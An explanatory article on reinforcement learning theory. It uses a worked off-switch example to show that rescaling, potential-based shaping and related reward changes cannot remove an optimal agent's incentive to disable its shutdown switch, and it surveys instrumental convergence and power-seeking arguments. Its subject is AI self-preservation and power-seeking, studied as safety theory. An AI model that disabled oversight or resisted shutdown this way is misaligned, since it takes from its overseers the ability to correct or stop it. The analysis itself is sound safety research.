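# Why policy-preserving reward transformations cannot remove power-seeking incentives

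## Rewards, optimal policies and the incentive to seek power

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a designer describes a task with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. An agent (a program, a robot, or any other system that chooses actions) looks for the way of acting that collects the most reward over time. Theorists also use this framework outside engineering, as a simple model of pursuing a goal.

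For many tasks, the policy that earns the most reward includes steps the designer never asked for. For example, a machine that earns reward by working may earn more if nobody can switch it off. Actions such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources are called power-seeking because they preserve or increase the machine's ability to achieve many different goals. An obvious remedy is to replace the reward function with one that keeps the task but removes the unwanted incentive.

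Some changes to a reward function leave the agent's best ways of acting unchanged. If those included power-seeking before the change, they still include it afterwards, so any change that removes the power-seeking must alter what the agent does in at least some situations. How much this rules out is harder to determine, and depends on what "best" and "the same task" mean.

### A machine with an off-switch

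The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of choices that an agent makes one step at a time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out a standard version with finitely many states and actions and no final step. Leaving aside where the agent starts, it has five parts:

M = (S, A, T, R, γ)

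S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the number the agent receives for that step, and the discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

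A small example is enough to make the whole argument. A machine has a job to do, and somebody may press its off-switch. In state W, the machine can either work and risk being shut down, or spend one step disabling the switch. Disabling the switch moves it to the protected state P, where it works without that risk.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | work | 1 | W again with probability 0.9, Off with probability 0.1 |
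| W | disable the switch | 0 | P |
| P | work | 1 | P again |
| Off | none | 0 | Off again |

A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The machine has a real choice only in W, so it has two deterministic policies, "disable" and "never disable", and can also choose randomly between the two actions with any probabilities.

The return is the sum of all rewards over time, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ:

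G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

That figure is the value of P. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent acts optimally from then on:

V(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected G starting from s

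The value of an action, usually written Q, is what the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

Disabling the switch gives no immediate reward and leads to P, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Working in W gives a reward of 1 and leads back to W with probability 0.9. If W has value 9, working once and then acting optimally has value 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0) = 8.29. This is less than 9, so disabling the switch is the better action and W has value 9, as assumed.

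The action gap is how much expected return the agent loses by taking one action instead of the best one and acting optimally afterwards:

gap(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a)

The gap for working in W is 9 − 8.29 = 0.71. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) uses the same definition. Skalse and colleagues use the "advantage", which is the same quantity with its sign reversed. Other researchers define one gap per state, the best action's value minus the second best's. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) credits this usage to Farahmand (2011). The two definitions of the gap agree when a state has two actions.

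An optimal policy achieves the highest expected return from every state or, equivalently, chooses only actions whose gap is zero. The optimal policy set contains all such policies. In the example, its only member is the policy that disables the switch. Requiring optimality from every state is stricter than ranking policies by expected return from the agent's possible starting points, as Skalse and colleagues do. Under their ranking, an optimal policy may do anything in a state the agent never reaches.

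The figure of 0.71 is the expected return an agent loses by leaving the switch alone for just one step. An agent that never disables the switch loses more. Its expected return V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V = 1/0.19, or 5.26, which is 3.74 less than the optimal return of 9. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) makes the general point that an action gap measures the loss from departing from the best action just once, and proposes a separate "policy gap" for the difference between whole policies.

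The result holds for a range of shutdown risks and discount factors. With the rest held fixed, disabling is the best action whenever the chance of shutdown exceeds 1 in 81 per step, a little over 1%. At exactly 1 in 81, the two actions tie, and the optimal policy set contains both policies and every mixture of them. At the original 10% risk, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.76 would do better to keep working, because the reward it would give up while disabling the switch outweighs the discounted value of the later rewards it would gain.

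### Why many goals lead to the same means

The calculation would come out the same whether the machine was sorting parcels or proving theorems. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro built a general argument on this sort of observation in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

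Omohundro's favourite example is a chess robot, chosen because its goal sounds harmless. A robot that has been switched off can't play chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by the robot's own standard. Omohundro concluded in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that the robot will act strongly to prevent it. This doesn't require the robot to fear death or like being on. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources, if more of them would improve its chess. Omohundro concedes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that there are exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, which has no reason to resist. Omohundro calls such goals "perverse" and thinks them irrelevant to most real systems.

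The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and a more guarded form. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that some things raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The words "wide range", "many" and "likely" make this a claim about most cases rather than about every advanced system. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Most people file a tax return because failing to do so would interfere with other things they care about, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file one.

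Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because it can often advance that goal if it is still around later. This holds even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. The reason is only as strong as the connection between the agent's survival and its goal. Software that can copy itself freely might have little reason to protect any one machine, but a strong reason to ensure that its copies keep the same goal.

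Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that a convergent strategy has to beat the alternatives, not just doing nothing. People often miss this stronger requirement. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but a $400 ticket will too, and a sensible traveller buys the cheaper one. The action gap also compares an action with its alternatives. Disabling the switch is optimal in W because its value of 9 exceeds the 8.29 that the agent could get by working first, not because it exceeds zero.

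Researchers dispute how far the thesis holds. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats self-preservation and resources as forms of power and reports two recent critics. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power among them, and Thorstad argues that the formal theorems on power-seeking do not support the claims made for them. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

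This dispute is about how common power-seeking is across possible goals. It does not affect the off-switch example, where the reward and the environment are both known and arithmetic is enough to find the optimal policy. The question of what changing the reward can do arises for any reward function whose optimal policies seek power, however common such functions are.

### Means and ends in a reward function

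An agent has a terminal incentive for whatever its reward function rewards, and an instrumental incentive for whatever helps it gain reward later. For example, Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) define a chess player's reward as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A player with this reward function will try to protect its queen because the queen helps it win, even though keeping the queen earns no reward in itself.

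Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, identify terminal goals with reward and instrumental goals with value, both defined above, and show how bad the outcome can be when a designer confuses the two. Their example has a common state that gives a reward of 0 and is slow to leave, an instrumental state that gives a reward of −1, and a terminal state that gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The agent can reach the terminal state only through the instrumental state, where it can also choose to stay. They score policies by average reward per step.

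If M is 20 and the agent has a 1-in-100 chance of leaving the common state at each step it tries, a full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. Suppose a designer notices that good things follow from the instrumental state and changes its reward from −1 to 1. Under the new reward function, staying in that state forever earns 1 a step, while the circuit earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays there and loses 1 at every step under the original reward function, which is the worst result possible.

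In the off-switch example, the incentive to disable the switch is purely instrumental. Disabling it gives a reward of 0, and work gives a reward of 1 whether or not the switch still functions. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) provides a useful test for this in its own model: if an agent's utility does not depend on the state of some region of the world, then anything the agent does there is for the sake of what it can gain elsewhere. The machine is indifferent to the switch in much the same way. It disables the switch because P has a value of 10, which comes from the work it will do there.

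This limits what editing the reward function can achieve. If the function gave a bonus of 20 for the act of disabling, that would be a terminal incentive, and an editor could remove it by deleting the bonus. The actual reward function contains no such bonus. Arbital makes the same point about air travel, where passengers buy tickets because they want to arrive somewhere and have no separate desire to buy tickets.

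### Rewriting the reward

Can the machine's owner rewrite the reward so that the machine does the same work but has no incentive to disable its switch? Task performance here means expected return under the original reward function, so the owner cannot improve it just by putting larger numbers in the new one. Starting from W, the policy that disables the switch scores 9, compared with 5.26 for the policy that never disables it.

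The machine's choice in W depends on a comparison between two values, and it will keep disabling the switch as long as that action has the higher value. Two proposed fixes lower rewards without necessarily changing which value is higher. The first lowers all the rewards, which may seem to help because a machine that gains little from its work loses little by being off, and so has less reason to prevent it. The second lowers only the value of the protected state P. This may seem to help because the machine disables its switch in order to reach P, and it would presumably make less effort to reach a state worth 5 than one worth 10.

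## Reward changes that leave optimal behaviour unchanged

Positive affine rescaling and potential-based shaping both leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. Scaling down every reward by the same factor, or subtracting the same amount from each, is a positive affine rescaling, so it cannot stop the machine from disabling its switch. Potential-based shaping can halve the value of the protected state P and still fail to stop the machine.

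### Rescaling every reward

A positive affine rescaling multiplies every reward by a positive number c and adds the same constant b at every step:

R′(s, a, s′) = cR(s, a, s′) + b

Take any trajectory, meaning one complete sequence of states and actions, and suppose it earned the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Its new return is

G′ = (cr₀ + b) + γ(cr₁ + b) + γ²(cr₂ + b) + …
= c(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) + b(1 + γ + γ² + …)
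= cG + b/(1 − γ)

The constant contributes b/(1 − γ) to every trajectory, because no trajectory ever ends and each one collects b at every step. (If the process stopped at shutdown, a longer run would collect more of the constant and this step of the proof would fail.) Now write Vπ(s) for the expected return of a policy π from state s. Averaging over trajectories gives

V′π(s) = cVπ(s) + b/(1 − γ)

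Because c is positive, the rescaling preserves the ranking of policies from each state, including ties, so the optimal policies don't change. It multiplies every action gap by c, so zero gaps stay zero and positive gaps stay positive.

Suppose the machine's owner halves every reward and then subtracts 2. Work now gives −1.5, while disabling the switch and being off each give −2. The value of disabling the switch in W falls from 9 to 4.5 − 20 = −15.5, and the value of working there falls from 8.29 to −15.855. Disabling is still better, by 0.355 instead of 0.71. Dividing every reward by a million would shrink the gap to less than a millionth but leave the optimal policy unchanged. The set of optimal policies changes only at c = 0, where every policy ties and the machine has no reason to disable its switch or to work.

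The change has to be affine. Skalse and colleagues point out that keeping the rewards in the same order is not enough. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 2 now and another 2 at the next step are together worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, which beats a single reward of 3 now. Squaring the rewards keeps their order, but the pair is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 and the single reward is worth 9, so the single reward becomes the better choice.

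### Adding a potential

Shaping takes its name from animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Designers of learning agents likewise add extra rewards to guide the agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. However, the agent may find a way to collect the extra rewards without reaching the goal.

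*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example in which an added reward changes the optimal behaviour. A bicycle on a short road loses 1 for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this for ever, so it does better by never finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar result in 1998. They rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

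Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without creating this problem. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On Klassen's road, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 to the reward for each move forward and subtract 3 for each move back. These changes cancel when the agent goes forward and back again, so the total reward for the two moves is still −2.

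The general proof works in the same way. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the terms that shaping adds to the return are

- from the first step, γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- from the next step, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- from the one after that, γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

and so on. The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the line below it. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. With finitely many states Φ cannot grow without limit, and γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so over an infinite trajectory the whole addition comes to −Φ(s₀):

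G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent has no control over the state it starts from, so nothing it does can affect this difference. Averaging over trajectories that start in s, and then over those that start with action a in s, gives for every policy

V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s)
Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. All the actions at s lose the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking stays put. The action gap doesn't change at all, because it is the difference between two numbers that have both fallen by Φ(s).

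Klassen reaches the same result for the optimal action values without following a trajectory. Writing V(s′) as the highest value of Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′ turns the earlier formula for Q into the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and take it away again. The result is

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = the expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)]

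This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. With discounting, the equation has only one solution, so the new optimal action values must be Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

In the off-switch example, a potential of 5 for P and 0 for the other two states lowers the value of P from 10 to 5, because working in P now earns only 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5 a step. But the step into P, which used to earn nothing, now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which makes up for the loss. Disabling the switch is therefore still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and working in W is still worth 8.29.

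Shaping also preserves the difference between any policy's expected return and the optimal return. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025, points this out and concludes that a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. The machine that never disables its switch still falls short of the optimal return by 3.74. The notes trace the result back to Porteus, who proved a similar one in 1975.

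The two families overlap. If every state has the same potential k, shaping adds the constant γk − k = −(1 − γ)k at every step. In the example above, subtracting 2 at every step was therefore the same as shaping with a potential of 20 everywhere, and it lowered the machine's values by 20. Skalse and colleagues connect both families to utility theory, where an agent's preferences between gambles determine its utility function up to a positive affine transformation. They treat return as utility and consider gambles over trajectories that begin in the possible starting states. The reward changes that preserve every preference between these gambles are positive scaling, shaping with the same potential at all starting states, and arbitrary changes to steps the agent can never reach.

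### Why no other addition is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Let F(s, a, s′) be any term that a designer might add to a reward function. In the fuller wording of *Inverse RL*, another set of course notes, their theorem has two halves:

- If F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then R + F has the same optimal policies as R, whatever the environment and whatever R is.
- If F does not have this form, then there is some environment and some R for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R.

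A short construction shows why the second half is true. Suppose first that F gives different rewards for two actions that both move the agent from s to s′. In an environment where the agent chooses between only those two actions, a designer can set R to favour the action with the lower F by less than the difference in F. Adding F then reverses the agent's choice.

That leaves terms that depend only on the two states. Choose a reference state z, and let B(s) be the total discounted amount that F pays an agent that goes straight from s to z and stays there for ever. An agent that goes to z by way of s′ collects F(s, s′) + γB(s′) instead. If the detour paid the same as the direct route for every s and s′, then

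F(s, s′) = B(s) − γB(s′)

and F would be potential-based shaping with Φ = −B. So if F is not of that form, there must be some s and s′ for which the two routes pay different amounts. Build an environment in which the agent, starting in s, has to choose between these two routes, and suppose F pays 1 more for the detour. Set R so that the direct route is better by half a point. The direct route is then the only optimal choice under R, and the detour is the only optimal choice under R + F. (If some of the three states coincide, the agent repeats the route in a cycle and the same comparison works.)

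Positive scaling is compatible with the converse, although it is not a form of shaping. The theorem concerns a fixed F that must leave optimal behaviour unchanged for every R, whereas multiplying rewards by c adds (c − 1)R, which depends on R.

### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain the theorem with an analogy from physics. States are places on a map, possible moves are arrows between them, and the potential is height above sea level. Without discounting, the shaping term Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is the height gained along an arrow, the equivalent of a gradient. A walker who follows a closed loop returns to their starting height, so the gains and losses around the loop add up to zero. The bonus that Klassen's bicycle exploited adds 3 on every trip forward and back, so no potential can produce it.

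With discounting, the shaping terms around a loop no longer sum to exactly zero. A loop of n steps that starts and ends in s₀ adds (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀). In the shaped off-switch example, staying in P is a loop of one step, and shaping subtracts 0.5 each time. Two finite routes with the same start, end and number of steps still receive the same addition, and all infinite routes from s₀ receive −Φ(s₀). Jenner and colleagues call a reward function conservative if it gives the same return to all infinite routes from the same state, and they prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly the shaping terms with a bounded potential.

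Jenner and colleagues use this to strengthen the converse. In Ng and colleagues' version, the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any state might lead to any other. A designer usually knows more. For example, the designer of a robot that moves around a grid knows that it can't jump from one corner to the opposite one, even without knowing where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge often doesn't make other additions safe, even though it leaves fewer environments in which they could go wrong. Shaping with a bounded potential is still the only addition that preserves the optimal policies in every environment consistent with the known map, provided that whenever a state could lead to two different next states, the map allows different actions to lead to them.

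Their framework also offers a way to test whether an added term is shaping without finding Φ. The test compares two routes of two steps each that begin in the same state and end in the same state. It subtracts what the term adds to the reward along one route from what it adds along the other, and they call this difference the curl. The curl is always zero for shaping. On maps where any two first steps from a state can be followed by second steps that meet, a term is also guaranteed to be shaping if its curl is zero for every such pair of routes.

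Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended shaping to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state, and Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended it to potentials that change over time. Jenner and colleagues derive both extensions from an analogy with physics. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, identifies a flaw in a method based on changing potentials that was designed to accept any advice without altering the optimal policy.

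### Everything that works in one environment

Someone who knows the environment exactly has far more freedom, because the new reward function has to preserve the optimal policies only there. Skalse and colleagues identify every reward function that does so. In their result, R′ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if one can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state so that, for every state and action,

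the expected value of R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R. Since the condition covers every state, the result fits the strict definition of an optimal policy, which requires the best return from everywhere.

Ψ is the value function under the new reward. It can be any function of the state, so it need not resemble the old value function. The condition requires every action that was optimal in s under the old reward to be worth exactly Ψ(s), and every other action in s to be worth less.

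To prove this, suppose R′ and Ψ satisfy the condition. Every state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(s) equals the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman equation for state values under R′, which has only one solution, so Ψ is the value function under R′. The actions for which the left-hand side equals Ψ(s) are therefore the optimal actions under R′, and by assumption they are also the optimal actions under R. Conversely, if R and R′ have the same optimal actions in every state, setting Ψ to the value function under R′ satisfies the condition.

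Rearranging the condition turns it into a recipe. Choose any Ψ, and choose a new action gap d(s, a) that is zero for each optimal action and any positive number for each of the others. Then set

expected reward for a in s = Ψ(s) − γ × (expected Ψ(s′)) − d(s, a)

Potential-based shaping changes Ψ but leaves the gaps unchanged. Positive scaling multiplies all the gaps by the same number. The full class of transformations that preserve optimal behaviour lets a designer choose each gap separately.

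An extreme choice is Ψ = 0 in every state. Klassen notes that shaping achieves this if the potential equals the original value function, which here means Φ is 9 in W, 10 in P and 0 in Off. Disabling the switch then earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and working in P earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Working in W earns 0.1 if the machine stays on and −8 if somebody shuts it down, an average of −0.71, the negative of the action gap. Every state now has the same value, but the optimal policy in W is still to disable the switch. Under the recipe, the average could instead be −0.001 or −1,000 and the optimal policy would be the same.

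The recipe fixes only the expected reward for each action, so the designer can also choose how to spread that reward over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. Working in W originally earns 1 whatever happens next. Suppose it instead earns 1.5 when the machine stays on and −3.5 when somebody shuts it down. Despite the apparent penalty for shutdown, every action keeps its value, because the average is still 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a fixed environment, redistribution is the only kind of change that leaves all the action values unchanged. It includes arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions that never happen. The designer cannot use it if the reward function depends only on the state and the action. The figures above also balance only while the chance of shutdown is 10%.

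### Three strengths of preservation

A reward change can preserve the optimal policies in one environment, preserve them in every environment, or preserve the ranking of all policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the changes that preserve the full ranking in a given environment are exactly potential-based shaping, positive scaling, S′-redistribution, and any combination of them.

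| What stays the same | Changes that guarantee it |
|---|---|
| The optimal policies in one known environment | Any change for which a suitable Ψ exists |
| The ranking of all policies in one known environment | Shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution, alone or combined |
| The optimal policies in every environment | Shaping and positive scaling, alone or combined |

A reward change that preserves the full ranking of policies also preserves which policies are optimal, but a change can preserve the optimal policies while reordering the others. The off-switch example is too simple to show this difference, because the machine's policies differ only in how likely they are to disable the switch in W. As that probability increases, the expected return from W either rises steadily, falls steadily or stays level. If disabling the switch remains the only optimal action after a reward change,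 the whole ranking must therefore stay the same.

The difference appears if the machine can also idle in W. Idling earns 0 and carries the same 10% risk of shutdown as working. Suppose the reward for idling rises to 1.5. Idling for one step and then acting optimally is then worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 9 = 8.79. Disabling the switch is worth 9, so it is still the only optimal action. But among policies that leave the switch alone, idling until shutdown now ranks above working until shutdown. Its return has risen from 0 to 1.5/0.19, or about 7.89, while working still returns 5.26.

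An optimal machine would behave the same after this change, because it would disable its switch under either reward function. A machine that had failed to find the optimal policy might well behave differently. Practical learning algorithms are often not guaranteed to find the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) state the stronger guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the order of policies by return as well as the optimal policy. Their own contribution concerns the speed of learning, which shaping can still change. They show that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective, depending on the learner's initial action values. Wiewiora had already proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner with shaping rewards makes the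 same updates as one without them whose initial action values include the potential.

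## Why these changes also preserve power-seeking

The argument that a policy-preserving change cannot remove power-seeking takes only a few lines. The definition of power-seeking matters more, and so does how many reward functions favour power in the first place. The latter is a separate question, though people easily confuse it with whether a policy-preserving change can remove power-seeking.

### The argument

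Take one environment and a fixed list of the actions in it that count as power-seeking, such as disabling the switch.

1. The old and new reward functions have the same optimal policies in this environment.
2. The optimal policy set alone determines whether optimal behaviour includes actions on the list.
3. Anything that depends only on the optimal policy set is the same for two reward functions that share that set.
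4. So optimal behaviour seeks power under the new reward function exactly when it did under the old one.
5. So a translation that removes the power-seeking must change the optimal policy set.

Step 3 is a case of a general principle that Skalse and colleagues state: whatever one can compute from an object inherits that object's invariances. Let f(R) be the optimal policy set for a reward function R. Let h be a rule that takes a set of policies and returns a verdict, such as "yes" if every policy in the set disables the switch. The verdict on R is then g(R) = h(f(R)). If f(R₁) = f(R₂), it follows that

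g(R₁) = h(f(R₁)) = h(f(R₂)) = g(R₂)

In the off-switch example, the only optimal policy disables the switch, so the verdict is "yes". It is still "yes" after the owner halves the rewards, subtracts 2 from each, or gives P a potential of 5.

Ties are not a problem as long as the rule is precise. When the chance of shutdown is exactly 1 in 81, the machine does equally well whether or not it disables the switch. It is then true that some optimal policy disables the switch, but false that every optimal policy does. Whether each statement is true depends only on the set of optimal policies, so a policy-preserving transformation can't change it.

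Removing the incentive requires changing the set of optimal policies, but not every change removes it. If the machine could do two different jobs in P, a new reward function might change which job it prefers and still have it disable the switch first. The incentive can also be removed without removing any policy from the set. If the owner makes working in W exactly as good as disabling the switch, the set only grows, but the machine no longer has a reason to prefer disabling the switch.

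The argument covers far more than rescaling and shaping. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that in a known environment the designer can pick any new value function. The new rewards could therefore make P worth less than Off, and the machine would still disable its switch to reach P.

### When the ranking of policies survives too

A stronger conclusion follows if the reward change preserves the ranking of all policies. The policies that don't seek power then stay in the same order relative to each other, so the best of them is also unchanged.

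The loss from choosing that policy stays the same too, apart from a change of scale. The only changes that preserve the ranking in a given environment are the three that Skalse and Abate identified. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting state, S′-redistribution leaves expected returns alone, and positive scaling multiplies them by c. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, its new expected return is therefore

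J′(π) = cJ(π) − k

with the same c and k for every policy. The k cancels when one policy's return is subtracted from another's. If π* is an optimal policy and π₀ is the best policy that avoids power, then

J′(π*) − J′(π₀) = c[J(π*) − J(π₀)]

In the version of the off-switch example where the machine can also idle in W for no reward, the best policy returns 9, the worst returns 0, and the best policy that leaves the switch alone returns 5.26. Avoiding power therefore lowers the return by 3.74, which is 42% of the range between best and worst. Halving the rewards reduces this loss to 1.87, but it is still 42% of the range.

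A change that preserves only the optimal policies gives no such guarantee. Raising the reward for idling to 1.5, as in the earlier example, makes idling the best policy that leaves the switch alone. The return from idling is then only 9 − 7.89 = 1.11 below the optimum under the new reward function, but 9 below it under the original, because an idle machine does no work. If the owner then locked the switch so that the machine couldn't disable it, the machine would go back to work under the original rewards, but under the new ones it would idle until somebody shut it down.

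A designer might instead want a single corrective term F that can be added to any reward function in the environment without changing which policies are optimal. Jenner and colleagues prove that such a term also preserves the full ranking of policies. Their proof starts with a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Every policy must remain optimal after F is added, so all policies have the same expected return under F alone. Adding F to any other reward function therefore changes every policy's return by that same amount. F cannot contain a net penalty for disabling the switch, because an agent rewarded only by F would then avoid disabling it.

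### Is this a tautology?

The conclusion follows trivially once we know that an edit to the rewards leaves the machine's best behaviour unchanged. It is harder to show that a particular edit preserves the optimal policies, since this often isn't apparent from the new rewards.

Suppose the owner tries to make the machine accept shutdown by giving it a reward of 10 whenever somebody shuts it down, and balances this by giving no reward for work in W when the machine stays on. The average reward for working in W is still 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so this is an S′-redistribution. Working in W is still worth 8.29 and disabling the switch is still worth 9, so the machine disables the switch even though shutdown is now the only outcome rewarded in W.

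The owner can also use this argument to screen such proposals by looking for a state where an optimal agent would act differently under the new rewards. If no such state exists, the proposal cannot remove the incentive.

It also rules out inferring a new reward function from the machine's behaviour in the hope that it will contain the task without the power-seeking. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited observation of an optimal policy that uses every optimal action identifies the reward function only up to policy-preserving transformations. Every reward function consistent with the machine's policy therefore makes disabling the switch optimal. Some inference methods assume that the agent favours better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that two standard methods of this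 kind are guaranteed to recover the correct ranking of all policies if their assumptions about the agent are right. The inferred reward function would then also preserve, up to scale, the reward the agent loses by avoiding power.

Philosophers have made a similar complaint about claims that power is useful. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, it is useful by definition, just as free birthday candles are. Tarsney, who defends a different definition, replies that elementary results can still be informative. For example, it is easy to prove that free information never makes an ideally rational agent worse off, and this result is useful even though information is rarely free.

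A critic could also use Gallow's example to challenge step 2 of the argument about reward changes, which requires a list of power-seeking actions that doesn't change with the reward function. If power means the ability to achieve the agent's own ends, the list may change. Suppose an action counts as power-seeking when it leads to a state of higher value. Disabling the switch originally qualifies, because it takes the machine from a value of 9 to 10. After shaping with a potential of 5 on P, it takes the machine from 9 to 5 and no longer qualifies, although the machine behaves exactly as before.

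A critic could also say that an incentive depends on why an agent acts or how much is at stake. Shaping with the original value function as the potential gives working in W an average immediate reward of −0.71 and disabling the switch an immediate reward of 0. A machine that looked only one step ahead would then disable the switch, which it would not have done under the original rewards. In that sense the reason for disabling has changed. Scaling can also make the action gap as small as the owner likes, which may matter for a machine that doesn't act optimally. Someone who wants these changes to count as removing the incentive can reject step 2, but they would then be using a definition under which the incentive can disappear while an optimal machine still disables its switch.

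### How many reward functions favour power?

The argument doesn't imply that every reward function favours power, and policy-preserving transformations can't create an incentive to seek power where there was none. With a discount factor below about 0.76, the machine does better to leave its switch alone, and that remains true after any such transformation.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) is the best-known attempt to establish how common power-seeking is. It uses an environment with eight states, in which the reward depends only on the state. From the start state, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or go to a terminal state that it can never leave. Each room has an entrance and two other states, A1 and A2 on the left and B1 and B2 on the right. The agent can't return to the start state or to an entrance, and it can't stay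 in A2.

| First move | Where the agent can spend the long run |
|---|---|
| Left | In A1, or alternating between A1 and A2 |
| Right | In B1, in B2, or alternating between them |
| Terminal state | In the terminal state |

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average of how well an agent could do from there across a range of goals. They write it POWER, to distinguish it from the everyday word:

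POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over a distribution of reward functions

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The terminal state then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only receive that state's reward. B1 and B2 each have a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can settle in whichever state has the higher reward. A1 has a POWER of about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, which is between the other values because the agent can reach A2 from there, but only on every other step.

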